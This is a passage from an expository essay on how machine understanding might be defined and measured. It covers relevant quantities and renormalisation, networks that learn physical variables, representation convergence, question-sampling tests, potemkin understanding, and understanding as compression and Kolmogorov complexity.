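This means that how fast each coupling gₐ changes depends on the scale and on the current values of all the couplings. The functions βₐ differ from one system to another. When the couplings are small, each rate is roughly a weighted sum of them. Jakovac and colleagues simplify further by assuming that the same combinations of couplings evolve separately at every scale. Each combination cₙ then has its own equation:

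dcₙ/dk = λₙ(k) cₙ.

If λₙ is negative, the combination grows as the view gets coarser, and the corresponding term is relevant. If λₙ is positive, the combination shrinks and the term is irrelevant. Suppose two combinations start equal, with λ fixed at −1 for one and +1 for the other. Lowering k by 3 multiplies the first by about 20 and divides the second by about 20, which makes the first about 400 times as large as the second. The size of the coupling is therefore another measure of relevance.

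Since λₙ can change sign, a quantity can be relevant at one scale and not at another. Under normal conditions, temperature is irrelevant to nuclear physics because thermal energy is tiny compared with the energies inside a nucleus. For a large body such as a boiler full of steam, temperature is one of the main quantities, and the details of the nuclei don't matter. Anyone who claims that a machine understands steam therefore needs to specify a scale as well as a target.

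### Few relevant quantities or few irrelevant ones

Jakovac and colleagues argue that physics and image recognition are opposites in this respect. Their example from physics is the Ising model, a grid of pixels that are each 0 or 1 and influence their neighbours. They count three quantities as relevant to its large-scale behaviour: the number of neighbouring pairs that differ, the number of 1s, and a parameter β that acts as an inverse temperature. These three quantities are not enough to reconstruct a particular grid.

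The example for images is the set of white pictures, 256 by 256 pixels, that contain one black square. The row and column of the square's top left corner and the length of its edge are enough to restore the picture exactly. These three numbers take 8 bits each, so 24 of the picture's 65,536 bits are irrelevant and the other 65,512 are relevant. The count of 24 is slightly too high, because many combinations of the three numbers describe a square that runs off the picture. There are 256² + 255² + … + 1² = 5,625,216 possible squares, and specifying one takes about 22.4 bits. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels with up to ten rectangles needs 486 irrelevant bits out of about 240,000. Each rectangle takes roughly 25 bits for its position and size and 24 for its colour.

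The contrast depends partly on which quantities are counted. The 65,512 relevant bits describe what all the pictures share, a white background and a single black square. The slope and the solid balls are likewise common to every trial of the ball experiment, but they are not counted as relevant quantities. If we treated "Where is the square, and how big is it?" as a measurement, the square's position and size would be partly relevant, and the pictures would have three partly relevant quantities, like the Ising model. The real difference is that the task in the ball experiment is to predict a few results, while the task with the pictures is to restore every pixel.

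In *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) also make the number of variables depend on the task. They point out that predicting where a body will be requires different variables from recording its shape. They use mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. A network summarises each of two sets of data, such as earlier and later parts of a video, in a few numbers. The relevant dimension is the fewest such numbers that keep all the mutual information between the two sets. It is about two for a pendulum and about four for a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another.

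### Whether a single coordinate means anything

Even the relevant coordinates are not unique. We can describe the same position with different axes, which makes each new coordinate a mixture of the old ones. Jakovac and colleagues restrict such mixing to coordinates of similar relevance, so that a small change of scale does not require a completely different description. They argue that this restriction makes the relevant coordinates almost unique when there are only a few, and people give them names such as mass and velocity. With 20 or 30 of similar relevance, we can mix them freely without losing accuracy, so no single coordinate has much meaning on its own.

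In their explanation, neural networks with very different weights can perform equally well because recognising ordinary pictures involves many coordinates of similar relevance, so each network may settle on its own mixture of them. They also conclude that subjects such as meteorology and biology may need neural networks, and that scientists should stop expecting every complicated system to have equations they can interpret term by term.

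If they are right, networks trained on simple physical systems should learn the quantities used in textbooks. An early network called SciNet did. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) gave it 50 simulated positions of a damped pendulum and trained it to summarise them in three numbers, then use those numbers to predict the pendulum's position at a later time. After training, one number depended almost entirely on the damping and another on the spring constant, which sets the frequency. The third was nearly constant, so two numbers were in effect enough. The predictions were off by less than 2% of the pendulum's starting amplitude. For a simulated collision, SciNet stored the total angular momentum, which the collision does not change. Given planetary positions as seen from Earth, it recovered angles centred on the Sun.

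These results depended on the researchers' choices to vary the damping and the spring constant independently and to train the network to prefer independent numbers. If stiffer springs had also had more damping, the same preference could have favoured a different pair of coordinates, as with height and weight in the previous section. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that what makes a good representation is a choice rather than a property of the physical system.

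Later networks need less help. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) extends SciNet to find the equations that govern the quantities as well as the quantities themselves. *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) recovered a pendulum's angle from real video. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) recovered both the angle and the angular velocity from real videos, reduced to 784 grey pixels per frame. Its network summarises a short stretch of video and the stretch that follows in the same way, and is trained to make the first summary as informative as possible about the second, rather than to redraw the frames. Two numbers were enough for a summary, which had to draw on two frames because one frame shows where the pendulum is but not how fast it is moving.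 A simple readout recovered the angle accurately after training on 4 to 8 videos, but needed 256 for the angular velocity.

But the pendulum is also a counterexample to the claim that a few relevant coordinates are almost unique. Replacing the two numbers with any smooth, reversible mixture of them leaves the mutual information unchanged. Martini and colleagues warn that two runs of the same method, started from different random weights, can therefore find coordinates that look very different. The data determine how many coordinates there are and how the pendulum moves among them, but the researchers could recognise the angle and the angular velocity only because they knew what to look for.

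Networks can weight terms differently even when the subject is simple. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained networks that could build a law of motion from 172 possible terms. A mass on a spring needs only one term, since in suitable units the acceleration is minus the displacement, but one network gave significant weight to 42. Networks with different starting parameters differed greatly in how much weight they gave each term. In most of them, though, a single pattern accounted for nearly all the variation in the terms' contributions, and this pattern was strongly correlated across networks. The differences in weight came from terms that are equivalent for such a simple system.

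An even more basic reason for differences in weights is that swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. The units in a layer of ten can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. The many equally relevant coordinates of ordinary pictures may add to this variety, but finding different weights that work equally well is not evidence that those coordinates exist.

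### Whether separately trained networks converge

In the 2020 account, networks can differ in their individual coordinates for complicated subjects, as long as the coordinates together serve the same function. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text.

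To test this, researchers show pictures to one network and give the matching captions to another. Each network represents each item as a list of numbers. The two networks' lists cannot be compared number by number, so the researchers compare how the items relate to one another. For example, they find each picture's ten nearest neighbours and count how many of those pictures' captions are also among the ten nearest neighbours of the original picture's caption. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance.

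Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that other common scores rise with a network's size even without real similarity. Longer lists of numbers produce more chance agreement, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the captions and counting only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. After the correction, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one score that compares representations as a whole, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours.

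They concluded that networks converge only on local relations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mixes up two questions, whether the relations are local or global and whether the comparison uses the relations or their exact distances. The researchers joined all the items in each representation with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two networks shared. More capable networks agreed more on these global links too, but the trend weakened when the lengths also had to match. A shared link whose length differs by 10% keeps 91% of its weight in the tolerant version of this test and almost none in a version 100 times stricter.

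This fits the idea that coordinates matter together rather than individually, because rotating the axes changes every coordinate but leaves each item's neighbours the same. But it does not show that the shared relations come from the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

Similar representations may not mean similar reasoning either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports that language models from 2023 and 2024 had an average similarity of 0.875 in their earlier layers but only 0.274 in their later ones, where they compute the answer. The models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), though the pattern was reversed for mathematics. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, at 0.864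 against 0.612. The paper uses an uncorrected score of the kind that Gröger and colleagues criticise, so the exact values are unreliable. But the result for untrained networks is itself a reason for caution, because these networks have learned nothing about the world and their similarity comes from their design and shared inputs.

### Learning and sudden insight

The 2020 definition assumes that the whole set is given, but a learner meets its members one at a time. With a single picture, every detail seems to matter. As more pictures arrive, some details turn out to vary, and after 2ⁿ different pictures there are n irrelevant bits. Jakovac and colleagues suggest that a learner without labels can judge relevance by how fast things change. It need not store what never changes and can ignore what changes too fast to have much effect. The resulting description is lossy, and the difficulty is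 deciding how much to leave out, because a learner that keeps too little detail can miss something important, such as a panther in the grass.

One proposal for harder subjects is that a quantity is relevant if it influences the future values of other relevant quantities. This definition is circular, but the method of Martini and colleagues shows that a very similar one can work. Their network searches for numbers that predict their own future values.

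A learner can mistakenly treat an irrelevant quantity as relevant, usually because its examples are unrepresentative. Jakovac and colleagues explain superstition this way. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) gives a simpler example, in which a collection of kitchen pictures fits "indoors" or "white stuff" as well as it fits "kitchen". More varied examples can expose the error. When Fu and colleagues gave their networks one physical system after another, some that did well on the spring failed on the pendulum or on gravity. Others failed at first but succeeded after harder systems ruled out incorrect theories.

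The opposite error is to leave out a quantity that matters, which makes results look random. Someone who timed rolling balls without noting which were hollow would get 0.30 seconds on some runs and 0.33 on others for no apparent reason. Jakovac and colleagues identify the "eureka" experience with finding the missing quantity. This account explains why an insight improves predictions, but not why it feels sudden, since a learner could also find the quantity by slow elimination. It also doesn't cover insights that need no new quantity, such as noticing that parity connects three already visible bits.

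An effect can also be easy to overlook because it is small in the data. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video models on simulated lamps swinging in earthquakes, without building any law of motion into the training. A real pendulum takes 7.1% longer per swing when released at 60° than at 10°. The part of the motion responsible for this made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, yet five of the models reproduced the effect after seeing two seconds of motion. A learner that discarded everything with a small amplitude might have lost it. Given a single still picture of a lamp held at 60°, only one model reproduced the effect, and another left the lamp hanging motionless in mid-air. That model had learned how pendulums swing but could not work out the lamp's state from one picture. These tests of behaviour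 do not show whether any model has a separate coordinate for the angle.

All these learners work with data that somebody else has chosen. Achille and Soatto argue that to understand a physical object, a learner must be able to control what it observes, for instance by moving to see the object from another side. On their definition, a learner understands a concept if, after finitely many observations, it settles permanently on a program that captures all the concept's instances. For π, that program would produce the digits. Even when a learner controls what it observes, an outside observer cannot in general be sure after any finite time that it has settled, so a machine that appears to have had an insight still needs further testing.

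## Understanding as answering questions drawn from a distribution

Leyton-Brown and Shoham assign probabilities to questions rather than inputs, and define understanding as answering those questions well. An examiner can therefore calculate how many questions she needs to ask.

### The two conditions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham call the target, such as arithmetic or magnetism, the scope. It consists of a set of questions and a probability distribution Δ over them, which sets how likely each question is. The definition also uses a set of possible answers, including "I don't know", and a scoring function S that gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. They call an answer ridiculous if it scores 0.

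The examiner chooses a passing grade PG, such as 0.7, and a much lower limit RID on the probability of a ridiculous answer. If ans(q) is the system's answer to question q, the system understands the scope when both of these conditions hold for a question drawn from Δ:

E[S(q, ans(q))] ≥ PG

P[S(q, ans(q)) = 0] ≤ RID.

The average mark must reach the passing grade, and the rate of ridiculous answers must not exceed the limit. A program that got 99% of sums right but returned absurd totals for the other 1% would have an average mark of 0.99 and still fail if the limit were 0.0005. The limit is above zero because people who understand a subject occasionally lapse, and because no finite test could show that a system never does.

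The mark for "I don't know" depends on the question. It might be 0 for "What is 1 + 1?", but it should be high for the unsolved problem of whether P = NP. The scope also has to suit the claim, since a tenth-grader and a Fields medallist understand arithmetic in different senses. It should include natural rephrasings of each question, so that a system cannot pass by learning only one wording.

### The pragmatist defence

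Leyton-Brown and Shoham defend this ability-based account with an argument from the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held in 1878 that our idea of a thing's practical effects is our whole idea of the thing. If he was right, two concepts with the same practical effects are the same concept, so once we know that a system would answer well throughout the scope, there is nothing more to learn about whether it "actually" understands.

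A lookup table that covered the whole scope would therefore understand it. That will bother anyone who agrees with Block, although no such table could exist for a large scope. The defence also assumes that answers are the only practical effects that matter. Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit that a dog can show understanding by obeying a command, and that a friend can show it with a comforting embrace, but they leave such cases out because the debate about language models is mostly about answering questions.

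Under Peirce's principle, a system's internals can still be useful to an examiner. The definition covers every question in the scope, including those nobody will ever ask, and looking inside the system may be an efficient way to predict how it would answer them.

### How many questions a test needs

One way to choose the limit is to decide how many questions a system should answer without giving a ridiculous answer. If it should get through 100 questions 95% of the time, then (1 − RID)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95, and RID is about 0.0005, or one ridiculous answer in roughly 2,000.

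Now suppose a system answers n randomly drawn questions without a single ridiculous answer. A system exactly at the limit would do this with probability (1 − RID)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − RID) ≈ 5,840.

The test needs about 5,800 questions, 58 times as many as the run of 100 it is meant to guarantee. If three answers are ridiculous, 10,000 questions are too few, but 100,000 are enough. Showing that a system is over the limit takes far fewer questions, and 1,000 are enough when 1% of its answers are ridiculous. Estimating the average mark also takes fewer questions. If a system averages 0.9 over 100 questions, we can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.81.

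The calculation works for a scope of any size, as long as the questions are independent random draws. Marking is usually the main expense. Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimate that human marking costs $5 to $50 per answer, so 5,840 answers would cost between about $29,000 and $292,000. The examiner would have to pay again each time the developers retrained the model.

### What explanations can save

If a pupil multiplies 47 by 38 correctly and shows a sound method, a teacher has little reason to ask about 48 times 39. Leyton-Brown and Shoham apply the same reasoning to machines. If sound procedures cover questions with total probability p and never give ridiculous answers, the examiner need only sample the remaining questions, where the rate of ridiculous answers can be as high as RID/(1 − p). The test shrinks from 5,840 questions to about 2,920 if the procedures cover half of the scope, and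 to about 580 if they cover 90%.

The saving assumes that the system actually used the procedure it gave, and that it could and would use it on every question the procedure covers. A conversation with ChatGPT in November 2023 shows why an explanation in words is not enough. Leyton-Brown and Shoham told it that event B happened during A, and that C started after A did and ended before B did. They asked whether B or C started first, which this information does not settle. ChatGPT chose B, explaining that C must have started later because it ended earlier. When they reminded it that events have duration, it switched to C and gave another confident explanation.

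They therefore accept only unambiguous procedures, such as code, an equation or a table. An examiner who runs the code herself no longer needs either assumption, but she has then tested the code rather than the model. A model that can write a correct multiplication program may still make mistakes when it multiplies without running one, so the system that understands multiplication would be the model together with the program.

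### The verdict depends on the questions

Suppose a system averages 0.9 on one kind of question and 0.2 on another. If the second kind makes up 10% of the test, the overall average is 0.83. If it makes up half, the average is 0.55. With a passing grade of 0.7, the system understands the scope as long as the harder questions make up less than about 29% of it. Whether the system stays within the limit on ridiculous answers also depends on the mix of questions. If it gives ridiculous answers only on one topic, and to 1% of the questions there, it passes when that topic is 1% of the test and fails when it is 10%.

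Two people who disagree about whether a machine understands may therefore be disagreeing about which distribution of questions to use. They can make progress by writing down both distributions and running both tests. But Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the scope as given, and for a subject such as medicine, no distribution is the obvious choice. Questions could be weighted by how often patients ask them, by how much harm a wrong answer would do, or by how hard they are.

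Even in arithmetic, randomly drawn questions can miss basic errors. One process they mention draws two numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and one of the four basic operations. Both numbers would be below 10 about once in ten billion draws, so a system that gave nonsense for 2 + 2 would almost certainly pass. They recognise a related danger, that examiners may leave out questions whose answers seem too obvious. They are not sure how serious this is, since a system without basic knowledge should eventually fail on harder questions too.

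Tests of current models suggest that the choice of questions matters a lot. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models that lead its general index of capabilities. Anyone who had seen only the index would have expected a better result, though the difference may be due partly to a stricter standard and not only to different tasks.

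### Errors and admitting ignorance in current models

In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that language models did well in very narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities, but understood no "nontrivial domains". Those models are long out of date. Current models are much better at earning a passing grade, but their record of avoiding ridiculous answers is more mixed.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their scores averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time over repeated attempts and closely related questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Leaving out obvious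 questions is therefore a real danger, because models that do well on advanced mathematics can still make mistakes when counting mugs in a picture.

If a wrong answer to such an easy question counts as ridiculous, an error rate of 2% to 4% is 40 to 80 times the limit of 0.0005. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. If that share holds for the best five, their other errors come to at least 0.5% of all the questions. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because it is shocking when a leading model fails them, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

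The best models also succeeded at least once in every group of related questions, which suggests that their failures were lapses rather than missing abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this difference in terms of competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (how that capacity shows on a particular occasion). It warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet either. A limit of one absurd answer in 2,000 may well be such a standard, which could be checked by giving people the same test.

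Developers also publish their own error rates, which can depend heavily on how they measure them. At the launch of an earlier version of Astra, OpenAI's web page first gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it presents false statements as fact) as 4.2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026). Within about three hours, the figure was 2%. The published rate for the previous model also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance.

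Admitting ignorance is a separate skill from answering correctly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions from many fields and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, compared with 57% for the best model in spring 2026. Its score was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. It therefore gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on about two thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Since no model got more than 68% right, it answered at most 14% incorrectly.

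Whether Fable would reach a passing grade of 0.7 on this test depends on the marks for "I don't know". Suppose wrong answers score almost nothing and the model declined to answer the remaining 10% of the questions. Its average is 0.68, a fail, if declining also scores nothing, but 0.71, a pass, if declining scores 0.3. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, goes further and treats recognising the limits of one's knowledge as a separate test of understanding.

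### Tests designed for people

Teachers can test a student's understanding with a few dozen questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people but might not work for machines.

They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives 1 to every example or definition it counts as valid and 0 to every other. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions K such that, for any f in Fₕ,

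if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in K, then f = f*.

Suppose people can have only three ideas of a haiku. The correct one is three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. One mistaken idea is three lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and the other is any three lines. An examiner asks whether a certain poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku. Only someone with the correct idea will answer no, so this one question is a keystone. But a machine might use a rule that requires 5, 7 and 5 syllables and an even number of letters. It would also answer no, and would wrongly reject about half of all real haiku.

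Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress visitors. They conclude that a keystone is a valid test for machines if machines can have exactly the same interpretations as people. The test is also valid under the slightly weaker condition that every interpretation a machine can have is one a person could have too.

To look for such cases, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They misjudged whether a concept applied in about 28% of examples, and failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not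 rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for judging examples so that 1 would correspond to guessing, and published it as 0.55. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let’s look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling makes the failures look worse than they are, and halves all three rates to undo it. But Mancoridis and colleagues state that they scaled only the rate for judging examples, so the 40% figures should not be halved.

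Its other objections are stronger. Some students memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. The study did not measure how often people who give a correct definition fail the same tasks. Some of the material was also unusual, since the examples of bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The critic still guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time.

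Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address the worry about definitions by also requiring a model to judge several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept. This helped only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further examples right, and a model with 95% accuracy would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

In another test, a model that had correctly answered a question from a standard benchmark then wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. In one case Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then graded this answer as wrong. Models disagreed with themselves about 31% of the time, which the paper doubles to 0.62. The paper treats this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model can also wrongly approve a bad answer. A disagreement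 shows an error, but the error could be a slip in reasoning rather than a mistaken idea of the concept.

Evidence about people also weakens the premise. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models made similar mistakes when one word was changed in everyday causal problems, such as one about someone turning on a stove. If their mistakes are alike, tests designed for people may work better for machines than the Potemkin argument suggests. But this cannot be assumed for every subject, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise argues that researchers should not simply give language models tests made for humans.

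Leyton-Brown and Shoham's sampling test largely avoids the problem because it requires no assumption about how a system goes wrong. If using a concept is part of the scope, the sample will include questions about using it. A potemkin arises when an examiner tests on one distribution, such as definitions, and draws conclusions about another.

More recent studies find that the gap between stating something and using it is smaller in stronger models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights. Every model was better at comprehending a situation than at working out what it allowed a person to do. The difference in scores was 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol but averaged 30% for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

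*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) took problems that models had solved and changed them so that the usual method no longer applied. Failure rates ranged from 36% for the weakest of nine model configurations to 3% for the strongest. In some cases, a model's comments correctly described a number as the average over a layer, but its calculation used the number as a flow at the surface, so an examiner who trusted the comments would have given credit for a procedure the model did not use.

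### A scale for algorithms and a theory of composition

Reid and Vempala's five-level scale also defines understanding by what a system can do, but it sorts questions by kind instead of giving them probabilities. This preserves differences that an average can hide. A system that answered every question correctly on the three lower levels and none on the top two would average 0.6 if every level had equal weight, and 0.9 if the lower levels supplied 90% of the questions, but it would be at level 3 in both cases.

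Reid and Vempala assume that the system has some stored representation of the algorithm. Following the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, they take understanding to be the ability to manipulate this representation to reach useful conclusions. But they place no conditions on its structure, so in practice they judge the system only by its answers. A typical question from the top level is whether Euclid's method always takes more divisions for 2x and y than for x and y, when x is larger than y. It does not, since 3 and 2 take two divisions but 6 and 2 take only one.

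One version of the top level requires the system to determine, for any other algorithm, whether that algorithm always gives the same output as the original. By Rice's theorem, no program can do this for every algorithm, so the top level is impossible to reach if taken literally. The definition must therefore restrict which algorithms are compared, and choosing them raises the same difficulty as choosing a scope.

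To check the scale, Reid and Vempala gave the same questions to versions of GPT and to students. They expected marks to fall from one level to the next and doctoral students to do better than undergraduates. They kept 23 of the 34 students, about four for each of the survey's six versions. They had removed students who said they did not understand the algorithm, but those students' answers would have helped check whether the scale detects a lack of understanding.

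Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, cover a wider range of behaviour. By composition they mean any process that turns a list of inputs into an output. The inputs can be questions, but also tools, sounds or a cup of apple juice. A system's understanding of apples is then the set of all pairs

(inputs, output)

for the inputs that a verifier considers relevant to apples. The verifier is whoever judges the system. Most people would count tasting the juice and recognising apples in it as relevant, so a language model's understanding of apples has a gap there however well it writes about them.

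The theory can also describe understanding that depends on help. Zhang and his co-authors imagine Bob, who is bad at identifying safe driving but has an excellent record in a car whose safety system prompts him. They call the safety system a catalyst, meaning an input that improves the output, and they describe learning as the ability to produce one's own catalysts. An examiner can compare Bob with and without the prompts, and need not decide whether the understanding belongs to Bob or to Bob and the car together.

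Zhang and colleagues state that the theory gives no criteria for understanding. It describes what a system does with relevant inputs and leaves the judgement to the verifier, who can be wrong. In their example, someone who cannot tell French from English watches a model handle French and concludes that it understands English. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition has a less visible form of the same weakness, because someone has to write the questions and mark the answers. Asking 5,840 questions will not establish whether a system understands if nobody available can tell a good answer from a ridiculous one.

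## Understanding as compression

Several mathematicians and philosophers have tried to measure understanding by how briefly a system can describe its target. A test made of questions needs someone who can mark the answers, but anyone can count the bits in a description. This measure gives a direct reason to prefer the formula for falling objects to the stored table, because the table gets longer with every entry, while the formula stays the same length however many distances it returns.

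### From good predictions to short descriptions

The string ABABAB… can run to a million letters, and "repeat AB 500,000 times" still describes all of it. A reader who has noticed the pattern can predict every letter, so nobody needs to write the letters down. Most data are only partly predictable, and the saving then depends on how good the predictions are. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured the surprise of an outcome in bits as

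−log₂ P(outcome),

where P is the probability that the predictor gave it. An outcome that was certain carries no surprise, one with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 carries ten.

Suppose a forecaster predicts rain or dry weather each day with 90% confidence and is right on 90 days out of 100. Each correct forecast leaves 0.15 bits of surprise and each wrong one 3.32, for a total of about 47 bits. A plain record of the weather, at one bit per day, takes 100 bits.

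Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain how arithmetic coding turns such predictions into a code. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities. If A always has probability 3/4 and B has 1/4, A gets the part from 0 to 0.75 and B gets the rest. The sender keeps the part for the letter that occurs, then divides it in the same way for each following letter. The message AAB ends in the interval from 0.422 to 0.5625. The binary digits 0111 identify this message because they stand for the fractions from 0.4375 to 0.5, which all lie inside that interval. Likely messages end in wide intervals, which need few digits. However long the message is, the code is less than two bits longer than its total surprise. Training a language model to predict the next token reduces this total, so it also makes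 the model a better compressor.

### Counting the model too

The receiver needs the predictor as well as the code, so a fair count includes both. If D is the data and M is the model, the two-part code has length

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D | M) is the number that describe the data once the receiver has the model. The model compresses the data if this total is less than L(D), the length of the raw data.

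A 1,000-bit string that alternates between 0 and 1 except in ten places can be written as the alternating rule plus a list of exceptions. If the rule takes 60 bits and the position of each exception takes 10, the total is 160 bits instead of 1,000. If the string came from coin tosses, the same rule would fail in about 500 places, and listing them would take about 5,000 bits.

Counting the model's length also discourages overfitting, or treating accidents of the data as part of the pattern. A complicated enough curve passes through every point in a set of noisy measurements and leaves nothing for the second part of the code, but the curve takes many bits to describe. The minimum description length principle in statistics is to choose the model that gives the shortest total code.

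### The shortest possible description

A two-part code depends on which models someone has thought of. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently removed this limit by accepting any computer program as a description. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x as the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The first million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program computes them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

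The value of K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program that translates Java into LISP has a fixed length, so a string's complexity in LISP can exceed its complexity in Java by at most that length. For long strings the constant hardly matters. For a string of eight bits, the constant can be much larger than the string, so the exact value of K means little.

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. A slightly longer program could then search through all strings in order, stop at the first with a complexity of at least a million bits, and print it. Besides the instructions for computing K and for searching, this program needs only the number one million, which takes 20 bits. It would be far shorter than a million bits and yet print a string that no program so short can print. (If the instructions for computing K were themselves that long,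 a larger number would give the same contradiction.)

The length of a file compressed with a program such as gzip gives an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity, K, but there is no general way to tell how far that limit is from K. A short description therefore shows that the data has a pattern, but data may still have one even if nobody has found a short description of it.

### Separating pattern from noise

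High complexity does not mean that there is much to understand. A string of coin tosses is about as complex as a string can be, and all of it is noise. In the 1970s Kolmogorov suggested describing x in two steps, first a set S that contains it and then which member of S it is. The second step takes log₂ |S| bits. His structure function

hₓ(α) = min { log₂ |S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }

gives the fewest bits that the second step can take if the first may use at most α.

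Suppose x has 1,000 bits, with 0 in every odd position and the results of coin tosses in the other 500. When α is very small, the best available set contains all strings of 1,000 bits, and picking out x takes 1,000 bits. If 60 bits are enough to specify the length and the zeros in the odd positions, the function drops to 500 at α = 60. After that, each further bit used to describe the set saves at most one bit in the second step. When α is large enough, the set contains only x, and its description includes all the coin tosses. The pattern is the shortest description of a set that achieves the lowest total, here the 60 bits, and the remaining 500 bits are noise. In an example from Grünwald and Vitányi, the first part of a record of the sky contains the laws of gravity and the second contains the errors of measurement.

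The second part corresponds to the irrelevant coordinates that a complete model stores in lossless compression, but the structure function also counts the length of the first part. Under the 2020 definition, a numbered list of all cat pictures was as good as coordinates for fur and posture. Here, a set that nobody can specify except by listing its members needs a very long description. But the structure function depends on K, so no program can compute it in general. For some strings, it also gives no useful division, because the only set that achieves the lowest total contains the string alone.

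### The claim that understanding is compression

Chaitin (2005) argues in *Epistemology as Information Theory* that a scientific theory is a program that calculates the facts, and that "comprehension is compression!" He credits the central idea to Leibniz, who pointed out in 1686 that any finite set of points, even one chosen at random, fits some equation. A theory as long as the facts always exists, so it explains nothing. Chaitin grants that people understood things before computers, but he thinks they could not measure how well.

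Chaitin measures only the length of the program, and in *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002) he says that he does not care how long it takes to run. This is a weakness because, as Aaronson's example of the primes showed, a description can be very short and still give no practical way to produce what it describes. Zenil (2019), in *Compression is Comprehension*, defends Chaitin's view but also expects a model to produce its result sooner than nature does. For example, astronomers solve equations to find out where a planet will be in two years without having to wait.

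Achille and Soatto set a looser limit on length, requiring only that the program a learner settles on be finite, even if the data never end. A truly random sequence has no such program, so there is nothing in it to understand. A trillion-bit program would count as much as a thousand-bit one, but a lookup table would not count, because any finite table covers only part of an endless sequence.

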